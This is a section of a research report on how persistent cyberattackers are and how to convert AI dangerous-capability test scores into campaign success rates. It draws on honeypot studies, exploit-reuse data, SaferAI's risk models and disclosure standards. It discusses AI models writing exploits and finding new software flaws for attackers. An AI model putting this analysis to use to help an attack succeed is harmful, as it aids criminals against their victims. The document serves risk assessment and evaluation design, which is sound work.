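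Four to five months passed between the first breach and the theft, but the attackers may have spent much of that time waiting or working on other companies. The campaign ended because it succeeded, so it gives only a lower bound on how long the group would have continued. The networks the FortiGate attacker abandoned are better evidence of how long an attacker will persist, because in those cases the attacker decided to stop.

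### What decoy machines recorded

Decoy machines, or honeypots, record failed attempts as well as successful ones. For *Picky Attackers* (2017), Barron and Nikiforakis ran 102 honeypots for four months, on servers at their own university and in commercial data centres on three continents. The machines received 12 million connections from 38,000 internet addresses.

In the first round, which lasted 41 days, 42 honeypots let anyone in after at most three password guesses. They recorded 5,143 successful logins a day. In the second round, Barron and Nikiforakis gave each machine a fixed password, chosen at random from the thousand that followed the 20 most popular in a large leaked list. The user name was the one attackers had guessed most often.

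Successful logins fell by a factor of about 160, to 32 a day. An attacker working down the same list would have got in within 1,020 guesses, so most attackers either stopped well before that or used a very different list. Barron and Nikiforakis suspect that so many machines have even weaker passwords that attackers do better to move on after the first few failures.

They also report that only 6.25% of attackers were persistent enough to guess these passwords, but they describe the figure as a comparison of successful logins with total login attempts. That is a success rate per attempt, so a risk estimate can't use it as the share of attackers who persist. Someone who got in after a thousand guesses would lower the rate far more than someone who gave up after two.

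Internet addresses are also a poor proxy for attackers. In the second round, 431 addresses logged in successfully, and 175 of them had failed no more than five times on that machine. The people using those 175 had probably received the password from whoever guessed it. About 90% of the 175 then ran commands on the machine, compared with fewer than 5% of the addresses that had done the guessing. Of 40 sessions that appeared to involve a person typing, 39 came from addresses whose users already had the password.

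The most likely explanation is that one computer guesses passwords and a person or program later returns from another. A count by address would record this as two attackers, one who guesses for a long time and then does nothing, and one who gets in almost immediately. Similarly, an attacker who spreads a thousand guesses over a hundred addresses would look like a hundred attackers who each gave up after ten. Attackers in honeypot data may therefore seem to give up quickly partly because of how researchers count them.

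Harder passwords also raised the share of successful logins that appeared to involve a person, from 0.21% in the first round to 2.9% in the second. The average attacker's persistence is therefore a poor guide to how persistent the attackers who get into a better-defended machine are, because the least persistent have already dropped out.

### Persistence with a method

Attackers can abandon targets quickly and still use the same method for years. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this by the cost of developing a new exploit, which is high compared with the cost of keeping an old one in use. Suppose an exploit works at first on a fraction θ of N machines, and owners install the fix at a rate λ. After time t, the exploit still works on

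$$N\theta e^{-\lambda t}$$

machines. Fixing 90% of vulnerable machines can take more than six months, so an exploit that worked on 10,000 machines in January may still work on 1,000 in July. A "work-averse" attacker keeps using it until the remaining victims bring in too little to delay a new exploit any longer. For plausible assumptions about how attackers value future income, the model predicts a wait of at least 100 days.

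To test this, Allodi and colleagues used attack records from more than a million computers running Symantec security software, with up to three years of data for each. They compared the flaws exploited across 2.3 million observations of attack pairs. For about 800 days after an attack, a second attack was more likely to exploit the same flaw than a different one. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

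Attackers also seldom developed a second exploit for the same version of a program. In the clearest exception, they exploited two flaws in Internet Explorer 7, but the code for one exploit was little more than a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second took almost no extra work.

That exception matters now that AI can write exploits. In the model, an attacker who exploits any available flaw is a special case in which new exploits are free. As AI makes exploits cheaper, mass attackers should behave more like this one. If their usual exploit failed, they could try several others on the same machine, whereas attackers in the Symantec data would have moved on to another machine.

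Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of people able to write exploits could also explain the pattern in the records, and that they could not link attacks to individual attackers. Their variables explain at most 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. The theory covers only mass attackers, not those that pursue a few valuable targets, such as the group that robbed Binance.

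### Does the chance of a break-in stay constant?

Older research asked a related question, which is how the chance of success changes as an attacker keeps working. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *Security intrusion process*, invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded their activity continuously. They proposed that an attack has three phases:

- a learning phase, in which break-ins are rare and mostly lucky
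- a standard attack phase, in which the attacker applies known methods and succeeds much more often
- an innovative attack phase, in which the known methods have run out and success becomes rare again

Within the standard phase, the times between break-ins seemed to follow an exponential distribution. That is the continuous version of a constant p: an hour of work has the same chance of success no matter how many hours have already failed. If the average time to a break-in is μ, the chance of at least one within time t is

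$$1-e^{-t/\mu}$$

A companion paper, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), suggests that engineers could therefore model break-ins with the methods they already use for component failures.

Attackers may also give up at the end of the standard phase. Once they have tried every known method, their chance of success per hour falls, even if the target has not changed and nobody has noticed the attack. The FortiGate attacker seems to have stopped at about this point. A capable model could extend the standard phase by supplying more known methods, or improve the attacker's odds in the innovative phase by finding new flaws, as Claude Mythos Preview did in OpenBSD.

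But students who attack a system at researchers' invitation risk neither arrest nor the loss of a valuable target. Their results provide some evidence of how long success takes, but very little of when a criminal would stop.

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) nevertheless used these student experiments in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* to estimate how long an attacker takes, on average, to break into part of an industrial control system when they already have a suitable exploit. They estimated about four hours for a team of two. If break-in times are exponentially distributed, such a team would have a 22% chance of succeeding within an hour and an 86% chance within eight.

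McQueen and colleagues considered a total of eight hours because the four hours might have counted each member's time separately. They chose eight hours "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because another researcher had suggested a few days, and applied the figure to both novices and experts. To estimate how skill affected attackers without a ready exploit, they had one expert on their team judge 20 flaws. They acknowledged the lack of data, but a reader who saw only the final estimate could easily mistake it for a measurement of real attackers.

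Holm (2014), in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, tested the constant-rate assumption on intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. Other distributions fitted better, and the time to a computer's first intrusion was closer to a Pareto distribution. That distribution has a long tail, meaning that some computers go much longer without an intrusion than a constant rate would predict.

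This does not necessarily contradict the student experiments. Suppose each computer has its own constant rate of intrusions, and these rates vary between computers according to a gamma distribution with shape b and scale 1/β. The share of computers with no intrusion by time t is then

$$\left(1+\frac{t}{\beta}\right)^{-b}$$

which is a form of the Pareto distribution. If every computer suffered an average of one intrusion a year, only about 0.005% would escape for ten years. If the rates still averaged one a year but varied with b = 1 and β = 1 year, about 9% would. Pooling easy and hard targets slows the curve here just as it does for benchmark tasks.

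A computer that goes a long time without an intrusion may be hard to break into, or attackers may rarely try. Holm's data group together all the attackers who got into a machine and omit those who failed, so they cannot show how long any single attacker kept trying.

### Where there is no usable data

Failed campaigns seldom become public, which makes known attackers look more persistent than attackers in general. Suppose 90% of attackers make ten attempts on a target and 10% make 1,000. With the Beta(0.1, 9.9) targets, 7% of the less persistent attackers and 37% of the more persistent ones succeed. The more persistent attackers account for about 37% of all successes, so someone who studied only successful break-ins would think these attackers were almost four times as common as they are.

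Much of the older evidence also comes from attacks limited by human attention. On the honeypots with fixed passwords, people appeared to follow up on only 40 of 1,383 successful logins. An AI agent could examine every machine it got into and return to the difficult ones overnight. None of the older datasets includes such an agent, and the FortiGate campaign still depended on a person to decide what to do when a plan failed.

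For several kinds of attacker, no usable data on persistence exist. State-backed groups that want one specific target are known mainly from victims' accounts of successful attacks, such as Binance's. Victims can't count the attempts of attackers who search for flaws on a private copy, and if those attackers run a downloaded model on their own hardware, no AI company sees the attempts either. The terrorism records that Yin and colleagues studied count an organisation's attacks across all its targets. No comparable records show how long someone would keep trying to make a biological weapon, and the novices in the laboratory trial had to stop after eight weeks. Any figure for these attackers' persistence is therefore an assumption, and a risk estimate should show how much the result changes under different assumptions.

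## Re-weighting a test score for attacker persistence

Re-weighting uses an assumption about how persistent attackers are to estimate how often they succeed. It averages the success curve over the numbers of attempts that attackers might make, instead of using only its value at the number the testers chose. The result is a campaign success rate, the share of campaigns that achieve their goal.

### The procedure

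1. Estimate the success curve, S(k). For k above the number of runs per task, this takes an assumption about how p varies between targets.
2. Divide attackers into types. For each type, state how many attempts a campaign makes before the attacker gives up, and what share of campaigns belongs to that type.
3. Average the curve over those types:

$$\text{campaign success rate}=\sum_j w_j\,S(k_j)$$

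   Here w_j is the share of campaigns of type j, and k_j is the number of attempts they make.

4. If a failure can close the way in, use the discounted version of S(k), which gives less weight to late successes.
5. Repeat the calculation with other plausible inputs and report the range of results.

If attackers also differ in how many tokens they spend on each attempt, each type of attacker needs its own curve, because p depends on the length of an attempt.

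### A worked example

Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts on average. In this invented example, 80% of the campaigns that use it make 5 attempts each, 19% make 100 and 1% make 2,000.

The table gives the chance of success for each type of campaign under three sets of assumptions. In the first, every target has a p of 1%. In the other two, p varies as in the mixed test, following Beta(0.1, 9.9). The last column also assumes that each failure has a 2% chance of permanently closing the attacker's way in.

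| Attempts | Share of campaigns | Same p | Varying p | Varying p, 2% closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 19% | 63.4% | 21.7% | 13.7% |
| 2,000 | 1% | about 100% | 41.5% | 14.0% |
| All campaigns | 100% | 17% | 7.9% | 5.9% |

The bottom row is the weighted average of each column. In percentage points, the sums are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{same } p:&\quad 3.92+12.05+1.00\approx 17.0\\
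\text{varying } p:&\quad 3.32+4.13+0.41\approx 7.9\\
\text{with closure}:&\quad 3.21+2.60+0.14\approx 5.9
\end{aligned}$$

A test score of 1% corresponds to a campaign success rate of about 6% under the last set of assumptions. Campaigns of 2,000 attempts contribute little to any of these sums because they are rare.

With varying p, averaging the curve over the campaigns' attempt counts gives the correct 7.9%. Reading the curve at the average number of attempts, 43, gives 15.7%, about twice as high. This is because a few very long campaigns pull up the average number of attempts, but their last thousand attempts add few successes.

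The weights must also be shares of campaigns, not of attempts. Campaigns of 2,000 attempts are 1% of all campaigns but account for 47% of all attempts. An analyst who took the weights from a server's log of attempts would get a success rate of 29% instead of 7.9%.

### Which assumption moves the answer most

Starting from the 5.9% estimate, the next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Campaign success rate |
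|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| Every target has a p of 1% | 10.2% |
| 1% of targets always fall and the rest never do | 1.0% |
| No closure | 7.9% |
| 10% chance of closure after each failure | 4.0% |
| Every campaign makes only 5 attempts | 4.0% |
| Twice as many campaigns make 100 attempts (38%, with 61% making 5) | 7.8% |
| The most persistent 1% make 20,000 attempts | 5.9% |

The spread of p matters most. Changing it while keeping the same average score and the same attackers can raise the share of campaigns that succeed from 1% to 10%. Persistence matters less here because closure ends most long campaigns early. Even if attackers were willing to make 2,000 attempts in every campaign, only 14% of campaigns would succeed.

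Persistence matters far more on a private copy, where the attacker's opportunity doesn't close. If every attacker made 2,000 attempts, the success rate would be 41.5% if p varies and practically 100% if p is the same everywhere. An analyst should therefore find out whether the target resets before spending much effort estimating the attackers' exact budgets.

The score is also uncertain. Suppose the 1% comes from ten successes on 1,000 tasks with one run each. The 95% confidence interval for the average p is then about 0.5% to 1.8%. If all targets were equally hard and nothing closed, the campaign success rate would be between 10% and 24%. But one run per task does not show how much p varies between tasks, so the lower end could be 0.5%.

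### From an attacker's resources to a number of attempts

Analysts have to say which attackers they mean before they can choose the weights. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers often leave this implicit, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Developers would write this description before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise they could see the score and then pick an attacker who makes it look harmless.

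Zhang is mainly concerned with models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot take them back after release. The attacker's persistence also matters more for these models, since no company can ban the user.

Money and time put a ceiling on the number of attempts. If an attacker has M dollars and T hours, each run costs c dollars and takes h hours, and m copies of the model work in parallel, the most runs the attacker can make is

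$$k=\min\left(\frac{M}{c},\;\frac{mT}{h}\right)$$

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes an attacker group roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, which spends several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Suppose each run costs $168 and takes 15.4 hours, like GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. In 90 days, one copy of the model could make about 140 runs in sequence. Conservatively counting a euro as one dollar, the full €1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs if none of it went on people, but finishing them in 90 days would take 43 copies in parallel.

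This ceiling applies to a private copy of the target, and an attacker may stop long before reaching it. The other attributes affect different parts of the calculation. Better technical skills may raise p, and knowledge of the field may improve the checker, so the analyst should not treat these attributes only as extra attempts.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a similar way to represent different attackers in a test. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example with better prompts, tools or scaffolds. Malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their ability to judge the outputs and their computing power. Testers can vary the setup to match these differences, which would give a separate success curve for each type of attacker.

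### When the laboratory curve does not transfer

To apply even a perfectly measured curve to real campaigns, an analyst has to assume that p has the same distribution there as in the test, that the attacker's checker is as good as the test's, and that the attacker's decision to stop does not depend on how hard the target is.

Real targets may be harder or easier than the test tasks. When p is small, halving it has nearly the same effect as halving the number of attempts. If p for every target in the example were half its value in the test, the campaign success rate without closure would fall from 7.9% to about 5.4%. The drop is less than half because long campaigns would still succeed against the easiest targets.

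Testers can at least look for reasons to expect such a difference. The Commission's Code calls for external validity, meaning that results should be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, and suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. For a cyber range, that would include any access the attacker received at the start, the defences the testers switched off and the absence of a security team. These differences can show whether the measured p is probably too high or too low, but not what its correct value is.

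An imperfect checker lowers success by more than its error rates suggest. Suppose the attacker uses the checker described earlier, which accepts 90% of working outputs and 5% of faulty ones, and can use only the first output it accepts. With the same 1% chance everywhere and no closure, success falls to 4.0% in campaigns of 5 attempts and to about 15% in the longer ones. The campaign success rate is then 6.3%, compared with 17% with a perfect checker.

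The easiest assumption to overlook is that attackers' persistence does not depend on the target's difficulty. Suppose half of all targets have a p of 2% and the rest cannot be breached, so the average is still 1%. If the assumption holds, 12.6% of campaigns succeed. If attackers instead recognise hopeless targets early and make their long campaigns only against vulnerable ones, 20% succeed. If the most persistent groups want the best-protected targets, and all the long campaigns are against targets that cannot be breached, only 4.8% succeed. The test score and the distribution of attempts are the same in all three cases.

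Records of successful campaigns, such as the Binance theft, have a similar flaw. They give only a lower bound on k, the number of attempts the attacker would have made before giving up, because the count ends when the attack succeeds.

### Separate priors for p and persistence

Test results update an expert's prior for p. Suppose an expert expects a model to succeed at a task about 5% of the time, and is as confident of this as if they had seen 20 runs. A Beta(1, 19) distribution expresses that belief. If the model then fails 30 times in a row, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 49). The expected p falls to 2%, and the expected chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 84% to 67%.

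Those 30 failures provide no evidence about whether an attacker would make 100 attempts. Analysts need a separate prior for that, which only evidence about attackers can update. For the shares of different campaign types, they can use a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two categories.

Suppose an analyst gives the 80%, 19% and 1% shares as much weight as ten observed campaigns, which corresponds to counts of 8, 1.9 and 0.1. The analyst then obtains good records of 20 campaigns. The attackers would have given up after about 5 attempts in 12 of them, about 100 in seven and about 2,000 in one. Adding these to the prior counts gives 20, 8.9 and 1.1 out of 30, so the shares become 67%, 30% and 4%. With varying p and no closure, the campaign success rate rises from 7.9% to 10.7%, although the model and its test score have not changed.

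If the beliefs about p and persistence are independent, the analyst can calculate the central estimate without simulation by multiplying the average shares by the average success rates. Calculating the range takes more work. Before the 20 records arrive, uncertainty about the shares alone gives the 7.9% estimate a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points.

Analysts usually combine several uncertain inputs with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input thousands of times and records the results. The draws should preserve correlations between inputs. For example, an attacker with more money may have both a higher p and more attempts, and drawing the two separately would make extreme outcomes look rarer than they are.

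### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, a research organisation, has gone furthest in publishing numbers for such calculations. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that SaferAI ran in 2025. The pilot covered one step, creating and installing malware, in a scenario where a criminal group attacks a company in the S&P 500.

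Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at this step at 25% without a language model. Cybersecurity experts then looked at five Cybench challenges, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve. For each challenge, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that challenge but none harder.

The experts' estimates were 30% to 35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The second case was hypothetical in the pilot, but it is now the more relevant one because leading models solve nearly all of Cybench.

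These figures come from quick estimates by a few experts. Seven experts answered every question, and the analysis excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The experts had seven and a half minutes for each first estimate and a few more to revise it after discussion. The question also didn't specify a number of tries or a deadline, so one expert could have imagined an afternoon's work and another several months.

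That omission could matter as much as the model's ability. If a group's 25% chance of success comes from a series of tries that are equally likely to succeed, it could reach 40% by making 1.8 times as many tries, and 65% by making 3.6 times as many. A cheaper or faster model would be enough to allow the extra tries, even if it were no more capable.

SaferAI's later method separates these effects. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate expected yearly harm as

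$$\text{actors}\times\text{attempts per actor per year}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}$$

They estimate the number of actors and the number of attempts separately because AI could increase the first by tempting new people to attack and the second by letting existing attackers work faster. Their "attempt" is a whole attack, closer to what this report calls a campaign than to a single try.

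*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine human experts worked through one of them, a ransomware attack on a small business. For every factor and level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates in the roles of five different experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible numbers.

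The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors or attempts, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a quantity has no such limit. Their disagreement about quantities, unlike that about probabilities, also grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. Expert opinion therefore offers the least guidance on the inputs that describe attackers' behaviour.

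The AI estimators had a similar weakness. In the scenario that both groups assessed, their probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. One of the December results was that attempts per actor were never the largest source of additional risk. The AI estimators had reasoned that more attempts would increase the danger of arrest and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them. Because these estimators gave lower quantities than humans did, the result is weak evidence that persistence matters little.

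AI at the level of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, partly because attackers rarely publish how many attacks they launch, and victims can report only the ones they notice.

Each draw in the simulation takes all its inputs from a single expert, so an expert who gives high numbers throughout produces a high total. This is worth copying, because mixing one expert's number of attackers with another's probability of success would hide some of the disagreement between experts. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out the possibility that more people attack when success becomes more likely. They also expect it to underestimate risks dominated by rare, very large losses.

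### Counting retries twice

An expert's probability often covers a whole campaign, including retries after failure. An analyst who enters it into the success curve as the chance for one attempt counts those retries twice. In the example with varying p and no closure, the campaign success rate is 7.9%. Treating 7.9% as the chance for each attempt and averaging over the same budgets again gives 47%.

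The December models contain probabilities of this kind. They divide an attack into tactics, such as getting initial access or moving through a network, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. An attacker may use one tactic many times, and once a method has worked, it will probably work again, so the experts gave each tactic a single probability covering all its uses during the attack.

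Suppose an attack needs four tactics, each with a 50% chance of success given that the one before it succeeded. The attack then succeeds 6.3% of the time. To allow for persistence, an analyst might give the attacker three independent tries at each tactic, which raises 50% to 87.5% and the total to 59%. But if the experts who estimated the 50% had already assumed several tries at each tactic, the correct total is still 6.3%.

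An analyst can make the same mistake when counting attacks per year. Suppose a group has a 25% chance of breaking into a company over a campaign of ten tries. If the analyst counts the tries as ten attacks and multiplies by 25%, the result is 2.5 expected break-ins at that company instead of 0.25. The 2.5 figure would be correct for ten such campaigns against ten different companies.

Estimates can also leave out persistence altogether. Murray and colleagues tell experts that a model can "solve" a benchmark task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. A model that succeeds one time in ten counts as unable to solve the task, although an attacker with a private copy of the model and a good checker would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 tries. Unless the experts account for this themselves, their estimates will be too low for the most persistent attackers.

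The safest remedy is to state whether each probability is per try, per campaign or per year. If an expert gives a probability per campaign, the analyst should ask how many tries the expert assumed. The persistence adjustment then needs to account only for the difference between that number and the attacker's number of tries.

### What persistence does not cover

A re-weighted score still assumes that someone uses the model to launch a campaign, so it does not fully address Lukošiūtė and Swanda's criticism that cyber tests measure only capability. They list four reasons attackers might adopt an AI tool: it cuts costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little skill, or helps them evade defences. The harm then depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and how many new attackers it brings in.

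Their example of a badly chosen test is one that measures the fluency of phishing emails. The researcher Cormac Herley had argued that some scammers deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible people reply. A model that writes more convincing emails would not be more useful to those scammers, so a test of how convincing its emails are would measure the wrong ability, even if the score were re-weighted for persistence.

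They also point to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a computer misclassify them. Researchers had written thousands of papers about these over a decade, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the mathematically optimised kind to do harm in a working system. Attackers who wanted to fool a camera typically did something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

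Lukošiūtė and Swanda ask for tests to include economic measures and more realistic models of attackers' behaviour. Their request still applies, although attackers have since used AI in real break-ins. Re-weighting and the expected cost per success meet part of it, but they do not estimate how many campaigns will take place or how much each success will cost the victim.

### What evaluators should report

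Most published scores include too little information for others to re-weight them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about their tests. Anthropic reported pass@5 for some virology questions, OpenAI reported pass@12 for hacking challenges and cyber ranges, and Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests. The comparison found no mention of such methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

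On a task with a 5% chance of success per attempt, the differences in attempt budget alone would give scores of 23% for pass@5, 46% for pass@12 and 92% for pass@50.

To make re-weighting possible, evaluators should publish:

- the number of runs and successes for each task, not only the average
- the limits on tokens, time and money, and how much of each budget a run had used when it succeeded
- what the model remembered between runs, and what the checker told it
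- whether the target reset after each failure, and whether anyone was defending it
- the attacker they had in mind, described before the test began

Singh and Singh give another reason to publish results by task. If testers make extra runs on the tasks a model has failed, the number of runs per task depends on the results, and an analyst who assumes every task had the same number will misread those results.

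Existing standards cover only parts of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what developers should disclose about chemical and biological tests. It lets developers withhold sensitive details if they say that an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, has seen those details, and the body confirms this. The same arrangement could work for detailed results on hacking tasks, which might show attackers where a model is most useful if they were published.

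General guidance on AI tests is newer and less complete. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, announced a draft guide that was open for comment until the end of March 2026. NAAIMES (2026), a July best-practice document hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, defers to other guides, including NIST's, on testing AI agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is where assumptions about persistence belong.

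### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring that tests match the attacker. It is voluntary, and the European Commission describes it as a way for companies to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for such models began on 2 August 2026.

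Companies that sign the chapter promise to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the attackers relevant to each risk scenario could. The methods it mentions include more computing power during the test, different rate limits, better scaffolds and tools, and further training. The European Commission text also says that evaluation teams should have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and that 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for most tests.

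The Code does not specify how many attempts are enough. The attacker with ten professionals and €1 million comes from the definitions for another part of the chapter, on protecting models from theft. A developer could use that description for a hacking test, but the Code does not require it. A company could therefore run each task five times and argue that it had matched a casual criminal, while a regulator might have expected it to match a group that could pay for thousands of runs.

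Matching one attacker also measures something different from averaging over many. In the example without closure, campaigns of 2,000 attempts account for only 5% of successes. But if each of those successes did 100 times as much damage as any other, they would cause about 85% of the expected harm. In that case, a developer should report the success rate of the most persistent attackers separately, because the average over all campaigns would be a poor measure of the main danger.
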